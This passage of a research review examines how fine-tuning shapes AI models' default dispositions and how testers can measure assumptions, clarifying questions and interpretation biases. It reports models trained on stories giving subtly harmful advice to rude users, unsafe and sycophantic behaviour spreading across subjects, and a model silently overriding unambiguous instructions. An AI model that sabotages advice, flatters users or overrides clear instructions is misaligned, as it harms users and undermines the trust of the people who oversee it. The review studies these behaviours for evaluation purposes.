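*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on short stories about people, then tested the models in ordinary conversations. The training data contained no assistant with the trait. In some stories, a helpful character gives good advice until someone insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice. When 100 of 6,000 stories showed this, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

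In a second experiment, the characters' body language suggested that they liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, but they never said so and always gave good advice. The researchers then asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between tasks. The table shows the percentage of choices in which it picked the more analytical task.

| Training | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting media |
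|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 38 |
| Neutral stories | 43 | 36 |
| Characters like spreadsheets | 66 | 61 |
| Characters dislike spreadsheets | 16 | 32 |

The stories contained no logic puzzles or requests for comforting media, so the preference spread beyond the tasks in the training data, though more strongly in one direction than the other.

Because these experiments had matched controls, they show how much evidence a single response provides. Suppose a tester knows that a model learned from either the sabotage stories or the harmless ones, and starts at even odds. A harmful reply to a rude user is about 18 times as likely after the sabotage stories, so one such reply should make the tester about 95% confident that the model learned from them. But when the alternatives are "likes spreadsheets" and neutral training, the likelihood ratio for one choice of a spreadsheet task is only 66 to 43,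 which raises confidence from even odds to 61%. Most default interpretations are probably closer to the spreadsheet case, because models without the trait will often choose the same reading.

The assistant also took on more traits from characters who resembled it. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one habit was easier to learn. On average, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive characters' habit, so the model had learned both habits and its persona determined which one appeared.

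### What makes a trait spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it had unintentionally favoured mentions of these creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

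The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For a rare behaviour, equal relative increases are nearly equal shifts in log-odds, so it was as if training had added the same amount to both. OpenAI also found goblins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and thinks that reusing replies written by models helped spread the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The habit came from tuning and appeared in many unrelated conversations, but OpenAI didn't want it. A default can arise in the same way, so finding that tuning caused it doesn't show what the developer intended.

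Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated why some behaviours spread and others stay put. They trained two models to show four behaviours, including goblin mentions and sycophancy, under each of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 tuned models. They measured narrowness as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The behaviour tended to stay narrower when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, though there were only 15 prompts per behaviour for each model.

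An intervention gives better evidence that this closeness helps traits spread. The researchers first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it did by default, then taught it a new behaviour under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblin mentions and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy. Ordinary assistant training probably happens close to the default persona, so traits learned there should spread relatively easily.

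How strongly a model learns the trait matters too. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. Across models and training settings, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a line:

probit(rate on the other subject) = a + b × probit(rate on the trained subject)

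The probit converts a rate to a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of −1 for a and 0.5 for b, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 16% of questions on the other subject. If it gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the prediction would be about 31%.

Lines fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth well for sycophancy (a median R² of 0.94) but less well for unsafe answers (0.67). Changing the learning rate or training for longer mostly moved models along the same line, but restricting which layers the training could change altered the slope. For unsafe medical advice spreading to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Two models could therefore be equally unsafe on medical questions but differ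 considerably in how unsafe they are elsewhere.

The distance between a test prompt and the training data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close 822 chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way were to the tuning data in the original model's activations. After tuning, the closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. These correlations come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer with the best result, so the link for any one prompt is probably weaker.

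Misalignment also fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content. They argue that this contradicts the idea that tuning gives the model an evil persona. A model told to be evil in its system prompt showed no effect of distance, whereas the tuned models did.

That is a good argument against a complete change of character. It doesn't rule out a partial change that is strongest in situations resembling the training data, which would also fit the results from Zhao and colleagues and from the stories. If that is right, a tester who uses only requests close to the tuning data will overestimate the tuned disposition, and one who uses only distant requests may not find it.

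### Drift without a trained trait

A trait's probability can also change when nobody has trained it in. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found this while studying whether a model can pass on a love of some animal through number sequences or maths solutions that never mention it. As a control, they fine-tuned models on similar data from a teacher that had not been told to love any animal. They tracked how likely the models were to name various animals when asked questions like "What is your favorite animal?"

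These probabilities should have stayed about the same, and on average they nearly did, but individual ones rose, fell or briefly spiked. The fluctuations weren't huge, but they were larger for animals with higher initial probabilities, with a correlation of 0.83 for the maths data and 0.87 for the number sequences. Based on the fitted slopes, the probability for an animal that started at 40% would typically vary more than for one that started near zero, by about 3 percentage points with the maths data and about 0.6 points with the number sequences.

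Some of this correlation would arise even if tuning disturbed every trait equally. A small change in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. A log-odds change of 0.2 moves a probability of 1% by about 0.2 percentage points, but moves a probability of 30% by about 4. A tester who compares common and rare readings should therefore measure changes in log-odds, or the common readings will seem less stable than they are.

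In one experiment in *Story Imprinting*, comparing the model only before and after tuning would have given the wrong direction for the effect. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on stories in which characters from prestigious universities argued for helping either future generations or people alive today, while characters from less famous universities argued the opposite. They then asked it to choose between charities. The original model chose the charity focused on the future 16.3% of the time. The model trained on stories where prestigious characters argued for the present chose it 44.8% of the time, and a control model, trained on stories that assigned the universities at random, chose it 69.2% of the time. Compared with the control, the prestigious characters had moved the model towards the present by about 24 points, as expected.

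The right control is therefore a model given the same kind and amount of tuning, but with the trait removed or balanced out. Training this control several times with different random seeds would show how much the reading shares vary by chance.

### How well trained models stand in for real ones

A trait may be easier to find in a model trained on that trait alone than in an ordinary assistant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first few words of random web pages before and after narrow tuning. The differences revealed what the tuning had been about, even though the pages were unrelated to it. When the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained on risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

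They also gave an AI agent these clues and asked it to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and the specific details over 30 times as well. The researchers suspect that the models overfit to what all their training examples have in common. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces, but sometimes made the model worse at learning the intended behaviour. The researchers warn that narrowly tuned models might not be realistic substitutes for broadly tuned ones, such as chat assistants.

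This concern also applies to open prompts, since a model that brings up investments in a joke will presumably bring them up when given a vague request. A test that detects a trait in such a model might still miss it in a commercial assistant, where the trait competes with thousands of other influences. Trained models are still useful as controls, but the most convincing ones would learn the trait from a small part of a large and varied dataset.

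None of the studies covered here gave a trained model ambiguous requests and counted how often it acted on each reading. *More Than Just Style* comes closest, but its indirect answers are replies to interpret rather than requests to carry out. The other studies used open questions, choices between named options, or prompts that lent themselves to harmful answers. So it is unknown whether a model trained to be cautious, for example, would choose the cautious reading of an unclear request more often than a matched model trained on neutral replies.

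## What deployed assistants assume and when they ask

Someone who asks an assistant for the emergency phone number usually doesn't say which country they are in. The assistant can assume a country without saying so, state its assumption, list several numbers, or ask. Its reply reflects two defaults, one about the user's circumstances and one about how to handle missing information. Researchers have measured both in widely used models, but mostly without comparing them to the base models or matched controls that could show where the defaults came from.

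### Whose circumstances a model assumes

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) first checked how often requests leave out details that matter. They used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 requests from five test sets. GPT-4o labelled 18% as incomplete, such as "What is the best team in the league?", but only 2% as ambiguous. Missing details are therefore much more common than double meanings, at least in the requests researchers use for testing.

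To find out whom GPT-4o's answers suited, the researchers gave it up to 1,000 requests for each of several user attributes, such as age or income, without describing the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different users, such as children, teenagers and seniors. The answers best suited people from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. They also suited people with a basic understanding of the subject better than they suited experts.

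Gemini's ratings are more convincing for age and culture than for income. When people rated answers to 75 of the requests, their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. Malaviya and colleagues say their conclusion needs stronger agreement than this. An answer can also suit one group without the model having assumed anything about who is asking. A standard pumpkin pie recipe best suits people who can eat anything, but a model that answers without first asking about diet has to give some recipe.

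The same study suggests one way that tuning could create such a default. When other models judged answers seeing only the requests, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When they judged the same answers with details about the user, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%. Human evaluators' preferences barely changed in this comparison. If a developer uses a model to rank replies during preference training, the reward may partly depend on the kind of user that model assumes.

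Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested assumptions about location more directly. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", had them translated into 12 languages, and put them to 32 models without naming a country. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses included the answer for the United States. Coincidence would account for 26% of responses, because other countries sometimes share the US answer. Indonesia's drinking age, for example, is also 21 in the study's answer key. The excess over coincidence ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

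The largest share of this excess came from responses that gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which made up 17.5% of responses. In another 8.7%, a model chose the local answer that happened to match the American one, such as 911 as the emergency number for a question in Spanish. Models replaced local facts with American ones in 6.5% of responses, as when a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the date of the US Constitution.

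Mor-Lan and colleagues found that tuned models included the US answer more often than their base versions in every model family, and they describe this as a downside of alignment training. But tuned models also gave more answers per question, and across the base-tuned pairs, the increase in the number of answers correlated 0.95 with the increase in US answers. In one example, a model answered a Korean question about "my international phone code" by saying that it depends on the location and listing the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan. The measure counts this as a US answer, although the model hadn't assumed that the user was American.

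The comparison is decent evidence that tuning teaches models to list more possibilities, but weaker evidence that it makes them assume an American user. Their choice of countries could still be biased, since they tended to add the United States rather than, say, India. To separate the two effects, a tester could look only at responses that give a single answer. The prompt format also differed, because the base models received the three neutral example questions as plain text, while the tuned models received them as earlier turns in a chat.

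Among countries that share a language, models favoured those with more speakers. The logarithm of a country's number of speakers explained 41% of the variation in how over- or under-represented its answers were. In Spanish, for example, Mexico and Spain were over-represented, and Honduras and Bolivia were under-represented. Corpus frequency would produce a pattern like this, because larger populations presumably write more text, but the study didn't measure how much text came from each country. Tuning tended to reduce these differences, probably because tuned models gave longer lists, which leave out fewer countries.

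Newer models make similar assumptions. In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models questions that called for an answer suited to the particular user. With no information about the user, the models' answers suited the user's country only 8% to 11% of the time. When the models were told the country, this rose to at least 99%. A model can't know where an unidentified user lives, so the low figure isn't a failure in itself. But most responses assumed a Western country instead of pointing out that the answer depended on location or asking where the user was.

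Models also missed hints about where users lived. When Okite and colleagues supplied a past conversation that implied the country without naming it, the four models gave a suitable answer 73% to 95% of the time. In one case, the past conversation suggested that the user lived in Canada, but the model recommended Harvard, Yale and Stanford as the best law schools "in the country". Irrelevant conversations made the hints harder to use. Across all kinds of question, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy was 74% with only the relevant conversation, 60% when that conversation was part of a history of 5, and 48% in a history of 200, close to the 46% it scored with no history.

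### A default user who isn't one person

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, give a good reason to doubt that these results reflect a particular person the model imagines, perhaps a fairly well-off American. They showed models a photograph, such as one of a thermometer, and asked for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. The preceding conversation contained hints that the user came from one of ten countries. A French user, for example, might mention the shop Fnac or give a phone number in the French format.

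With no hints, models asked to name the user's country most often declined to guess. When they did guess, they most often chose the United States, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL did so 94% of the time. But when choosing units of measurement, the same models mostly used metric, which Americans generally don't, and they gave prices in dollars. The models seem to have a separate default for each detail, and together those defaults don't describe a consistent user. A tester who knows which country a model assumes therefore can't rely on that to predict its other assumptions.

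Corpus frequency explains some of these defaults better than others. A search of web text found 113 million mentions of "USD", about twice as many as all the other tested currencies combined, which fits the preference for dollars. About 70% of the speed units in the same text were imperial, so frequency alone would predict miles per hour. But these counts have the grain-size problem, because they include every mention of a unit and not just answers to questions like the one in the test.

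The near-total preference for dollars is also weak evidence of sharpening, because Miao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to zero. At that setting, a model always produces its most probable next token, so a 60% preference and a 99% preference can give the same answer. The measured share would therefore look extreme even without sharpening, and it isn't a reading share in the sense used here.

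Models were much better at inferring the user's country than at using it to choose units. After one hint, the best model in each family identified the country about 80% of the time, but accuracy on the units rose much more slowly. After two hints, the models identified the country almost perfectly, and the units still lagged. This happened even though the prompt included a request for an answer suited to the user. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to work out the user's background first, larger models closed most or all of the gap. A model that gives a French user miles may therefore be able to identify the user as French, so its answer is poor evidence of what it can infer.

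Miao and colleagues also checked whether models favour their developer's country, using vaguer questions such as whether a photograph showed morning or afternoon. The larger Qwen model's answers changed in 1.5% of cases when a user claimed to be Chinese and in 3.8% when a user claimed to be American. This difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error for each country was about 4.3 percentage points, though it might also reflect a Chinese default.

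### Guessing, assuming, listing or asking

How a model deals with missing information could be a disposition of its own. Some models might tend to guess and others to ask, whatever the subject. But the rate of asking isn't a good measure of this by itself, because the sensible choice depends on the task. If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, W is the cost of a wrong guess and Q is the cost of a question, asking is worthwhile when

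(1 − p) × W > Q

Suppose a question takes a minute of the user's time. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes on a useless report, the model should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If a wrong guess wastes only two minutes, it should ask when it is less than 50% sure. A model with a stable disposition could therefore ask often in one setting and rarely in another. Its disposition would lie in how it weighs the time taken by a question against the time wasted by a wrong guess. In the block-building game, models asked far fewer questions when they lost points for asking.

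When a short factual question is ambiguous, models almost always guess what the user meant. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and used another model to classify the replies. Typically, more than 95% of replies contained an answer, and at most about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions included a clarifying question. Claude models asked more often than the others. When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models asked even less often, although the passages couldn't show which meaning the user intended.

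The models' ability to recognise ambiguity may also be weaker than it appears. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But without the passages, some also called more than 60% of the clear questions ambiguous. For those models, much of the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it may come from a tendency to say "ambiguous" when asked. GPT-4 showed the opposite tendency. It recognised about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

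A wrong guess wastes more time when the answer is a long report. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which search for documents and write reports with citations. They began with queries that three junior researchers had revised after an unsatisfactory answer. The original versions most often lacked a limit on scope (45%), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%). The team then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing test sets to compare how each agent answered the full and reduced versions.

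A missing detail could have a large effect. One query asked about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the reference to tonsillectomy, the agent DR Tulu still wrote about the drug but focused on patients coughing up blood, and its score for covering what the original query needed fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

The table shows how often each agent asked the user a question, or stated an assumption and went ahead, after the researchers removed every kind of detail they could. In the remaining cases, the agent showed no sign of noticing the missing details.

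| Agent | ResearchQA: asked / assumed (%) | ScholarQA-Bench: asked / assumed (%) | DeepResearch Bench: asked / assumed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1 / 7.6 | 12.9 / 13.9 | 12.6 / 32.6 |
| DR Tulu | 0.2 / 12.6 | 1.0 / 12.9 | 1.0 / 51.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 / 6.0 | 0.5 / 15.5 | 2.0 / 18.0 |

GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions far more often than the other two agents in all three test sets, which is some evidence of a stable difference in how these systems handle gaps in a request. GPT-5.4 and DR Tulu used the same tools and surrounding software, so those can't explain the difference between them, but differences in the models' size, pretraining or tuning could. DR Tulu's developers trained it to write research reports, and its public version doesn't support follow-up messages, so its training may have done little to encourage asking.

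The rate at which DR Tulu stated its assumptions varied much more, from about 13% of queries in two of the test sets to 51% in the third. A tester who used only one set could have concluded either that DR Tulu usually leaves its assumptions unstated or that it usually states them.

Stated assumptions didn't lead to better reports. In three of four comparisons, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that noticed nothing. This doesn't mean that stating assumptions does harm, because, as Wen and colleagues point out, agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious and any guess is likely to be wrong. An explicit assumption also helps the user spot the mistake, a benefit that a score for the first report doesn't measure.

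### The cost of asking more

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, followed conversations beyond the first reply, using simulated users who each had one meaning in mind. The user revealed a preference only if the model asked about it or guessed it wrong, and told the model to use its best judgement if a question was irrelevant. The tasks were answering factual questions, querying databases and drawing charts.

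GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both usually guessed first. On the factual questions, they made 0.81 and 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation. The researchers noticed that models often fell back on the globally dominant reading, such as the American version of a show over the British one, or a film over a radio programme. GPT-5.4's behaviour changed considerably with instructions about how to handle ambiguity:

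| Instruction to GPT-5.4 (factual questions) | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Detailed guidance on when to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |

Simply telling the model to ask removed about two-thirds of its wrong assumptions but made the average conversation more than twice as long. The model often kept asking about finer details of a point the user had already settled. The detailed guidance, which the researchers based on earlier mistakes, worked better overall. For charts, where fewer things could be unclear, even the simple instruction raised the share of trouble-free conversations from 20% to 30%.

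The figures for wrong assumptions partly reflect how the researchers built the test. They turned 1,142 ambiguous factual questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each possible meaning. A model that never asked and always guessed the same valid meaning for each question would be right the first time in 1,142 conversations, or 31%. GPT-5.4 and Claude did about as well, with 32% and 30.5% of their conversations free of trouble. Real users don't intend every meaning equally often, so a model that picks the most common meaning would be right more often in practice than in this test.

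A reply can also combine several of these strategies. *Asking but Missing* (2026), a study of data analysis, examines the decisions that a model leaves out of its clarifying questions. It counts a decision as open if the request doesn't settle it and the alternatives could produce different results. For instance, a user who asks for average sales per customer may not have said which dates to cover or whether to include customers who bought nothing. A model could ask about the dates and silently decide about the customers. Classifying the whole reply as "asked" would miss the silent decision. Repeated sampling may miss it too, because the model may make the same choice every time.

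A good measure should reward asking about the missing details that matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test designed around this idea. An agent receives a planning request and incomplete records, a simulated operator knows the missing facts, and a judge evaluates the agent's plans against the true conditions. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. Suppose a dispatcher doesn't mention that one van is out of service or that another is blue. Only the first fact could change the routes, so asking about the colour wouldn't reduce the agent's risk of a bad plan.

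This kind of test could help distinguish caution from a habit of asking. A cautious model should ask more when a missing fact has larger consequences, while one that has merely learned to ask questions might ask about both vans.

### Tuning that changes how models handle ambiguity

Training can change how models handle ambiguity. The LocQA comparison suggests that ordinary tuning makes models list more answers. Saparina and Lapata trained for such behaviour deliberately, using reinforcement learning to reward models for covering the valid interpretations in one response, each with its own answer. In *It Depends* (2025), Ellinger and Groh found that direct preference optimisation substantially improved how Llama 3.1 8B handled unclear references in conversations.

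Training a model to ask is harder because it has to learn when to ask as well as what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompts alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to help. They therefore used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The one for how to ask compares how probable a fixed reference model finds the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

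value of a question = log P(correct answer | request and reply) − log P(correct answer | request)

For example, if a useful reply raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the question's score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply to "Can you tell me more?" raises it only to 0.33, the score is about 0.1. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model did better on three tests than the strongest competing method, which used a larger model.

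*When and What to Ask* (2026) converts ordinary test questions into conversations in which the user leaves out a necessary detail or confidently states something false. Each conversation has a checklist of what the model should bring up. Training models to satisfy these checklists improved both their questions and their final answers.

These studies make it plausible that tuning causes a deployed model's tendency to guess or ask. They don't show this for any particular assistant, because a behaviour that training can change may also occur without that training. It is also unclear how far the training generalizes. A model that learned to ask about missing details in factual questions might still guess when someone asks it to edit a file, which would make asking a narrow habit rather than a general disposition.

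### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how they want their models to behave. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told assistants in live conversations to ask rather than guess when a request was noticeably unclear. The October 2026 revision puts faithfulness to human intent first. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, and OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

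In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

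These documents don't always settle what a model should do. When a programmer asks for suggestions to improve a function, the constitution's standard could favour editing the code, if that is what the programmer most plausibly wants. Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 4.8 describes a model that interprets requests more literally. A tester could reach different conclusions about what tuning favoured from each document, because the constitution describes an aim while the guide describes how a particular model behaves.

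A match between a model's behaviour and its developer's document is only weak evidence that training on the document's principles caused the behaviour. The base model might already behave that way, or the developer might have written the document partly to describe existing behaviour. Models from other companies may also behave the same way. In the simulated conversations, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made almost the same number of wrong assumptions in all three kinds of task, although their developers had published different rules. A tester could not tell from those results which model had which rules.

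A mismatch is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o almost never asked about the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test, despite the 2024 rule. The developer may not have trained the model on that rule, or the training may not have worked. Or the questions may not have been unclear enough for the rule to apply, since "Who played Annie?" looks like an ordinary question to anyone who knows of only one film. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards the direct answers that annotators find helpful, so models learn not to reveal their uncertainty, which is plausible but which they didn't test. If they are right, tuning would have made the model tend to guess, contrary to its developer's stated aim.

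A change in a developer's rules would be more informative. If the new rules favoured clarifying questions and the developer's next model asked more of them across many kinds of request, while other companies' models didn't change, tuning would be a likely cause. But the new model might also differ in its pretraining or in how well it recognises ambiguity.

### Interpreting a request and overriding it

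A model that departs from an instruction with only one possible meaning is overriding it rather than interpreting it. In December 2026, AlShikh reported that Claude Opus 5.5 silently altered such instructions in 42.8% of prompts, compared with 5.8% pooled across 13 other models.

A default interpretation can look identical to overriding the user in a model's output. A 400-word response to a request for a "short" summary may reflect how the model interprets "short", but a 400-word response to a request for 100 words can't be explained that way. A tester can therefore pair each unclear request with a version that explicitly states the reading the model tends not to choose. If the model follows the clear version but chooses the other reading of the unclear one, it has a default interpretation. If it gives the same response to both, it may be overriding the user or unable to do what the clear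 version asks.

Mor-Lan and colleagues ran a check of this kind by adding the country to their questions, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" More accurate models gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors, with a correlation of 0.64 among models above 70% accuracy. These errors can't come from uncertainty about which country the user meant. Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute them to a persistent preference for American answers, although a model that doesn't know an obscure local fact might also give the answer it has seen most often.

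## What can make a measured default misleading

Sometimes a default comes from how a tester ran the test. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Harish Gupta (2026) gave four models 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical, each under two system prompts. Gupta counted how often the models gave a substantive answer when they should have asked for clarification, refused or deferred.

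Claude Haiku 4.5 flatly refused a run of ambiguous prompts, which no other model did. The prompts had gone to the model in sequence, so earlier exchanges could affect later ones. Gupta reran the study with a separate session for each prompt and three repetitions, and found that the run of refusals was an artefact of the sequence. Presumably each refusal had made the next one more likely. Without the rerun, it would have been easy to conclude that tuning had made the model unusually cautious.

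The rerun reproduced the main finding that all four models often answered prompts they shouldn't have. The original rates, from 58.0% to 98.8%, came from the flawed procedure, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. The pattern also fits what Su and Cardie found for ambiguous factual questions.

Starting a new conversation for every request keeps earlier turns from affecting the result. To measure how much earlier turns matter, a tester can borrow the design of *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), which asks the same true-or-false question either alone or at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 and 21 turns.

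### Forced choices and free responses

Much of the evidence on answer format comes from political questionnaires. The Political Compass Test asks whether people agree with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and offers no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave it to ten models without requiring them to choose an option (*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, 2024). Four models never picked one, and the model that picked one most often did so only about three-quarters of the time. Most earlier studies had avoided this problem by telling the models to pick an option.

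The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance on each statement in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model shifted in the opposite direction on any statement. Since the statements covered many subjects, this one-way shift suggests that at least one format pushed answers towards agreement or disagreement regardless of content.

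Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems with surveys of cultural values. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the text of an answer, often shifted models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. They also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that included it.

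The forced choice may have revealed a slight leaning that the neutral option hid, but it couldn't show whether that leaning would affect GPT-4o's answers when the model was free not to choose. Similarly, if a request is ambiguous and a model must choose between "edit the function" and "list suggestions", it will pick one, though in ordinary use it might do both or ask a question.

Answer format can also change which model looks most biased. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on stories about men and women. In one, a girl finds maths too easy and a boy fears failing it. Asked who is bad at maths, Llama 3.1 8B chose the girl in multiple choice but wrote "Neither of them" in free text. Across 360 questions, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased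 in free text.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that forced choice misses nuance but uses it as a consistent basis for comparing many models. The paper cites research by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way politically across several questionnaires. That is some evidence of a real leaning, although questionnaires with similar formats could share a bias. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both an agreement scale and free text for this reason. For default interpretations, free responses to ordinary requests should be the main measure, with forced choice as a supplement.

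### Option order and the word "yes"

A model may favour an option because of its position. *JBBQ* (2024), a Japanese test of social bias, found that one model chose the first of three options 73.4% of the time. The instruction-tuned version chose the first option 0.3% of the time and the third 78.8%. If the same interpretation had always come first, tuning would have appeared to reverse the model's default.

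Option labels also affect which answer a model chooses. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models tended to choose whichever option was labelled "A". When one option was labelled "A" and another "I", small models favoured "I". This supports the researchers' suspicion that "A" was popular because it often begins English sentences, as "I" does. A model can therefore favour a label because of its frequency in the corpus, regardless of the reading it stands for.

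Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that the order and labels of the options still biased models' answers after the models were told that both were random. The standard remedy is to present the options in every order equally often and average the results.

Yes-or-no questions need a different check, as Vicuna's swing between two questions about the same sentence suggested. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts in several ways. One version named both options, such as "valid" or "void", while another asked only whether the clause was valid. In English, the yes-or-no version produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to the second option. Braun concluded that models lean towards "no", whether that answer means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear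 pattern in German or Polish.

Braun's own counts point to a different conclusion. He also asked "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" about the same texts. A model that answers consistently should say yes to exactly one question in each pair, so the average of the two rates should be 50%. For the English texts, the percentages of "yes" answers were:

| Model | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" | Average |
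|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 59 | 63 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42 | 78 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 53 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 92 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 57 | 49 |

Four of the models said "yes" too often, and GPT-4o was close to even. Braun reached a different conclusion because he compared how often the model answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" with how often it had chosen the second option, although "no" here means the first option. The original question also always named that option first, so some of the change he observed could have come from the model losing a preference for whatever came first. The excess of "yes" may partly reflect trouble with the word "disagree", so it isn't firm evidence of a general lean toward "yes" either. But a tester who asks only one question of each pair can't detect any such lean.

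### Stable rankings

A tester may be able to say that one model favours a reading more than another does, even if neither model's reading share is stable. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two legitimate options, one of which counted towards a value such as autonomy. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the researchers reframed the scenarios, but the models' rankings agreed significantly better than chance across topics, roles, languages and temperatures.

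The study kept the order of the options fixed. The counted option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that preferred second options would therefore score high on every topic and in both languages, and its rank would be stable because of option order, not because of how it interpreted the scenarios. Didenko and colleagues mention a pilot that found no substantial order effects, but they no longer have its sample size or effect sizes. They plan to repeat the test with the order reversed.

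### Context the tester overlooks

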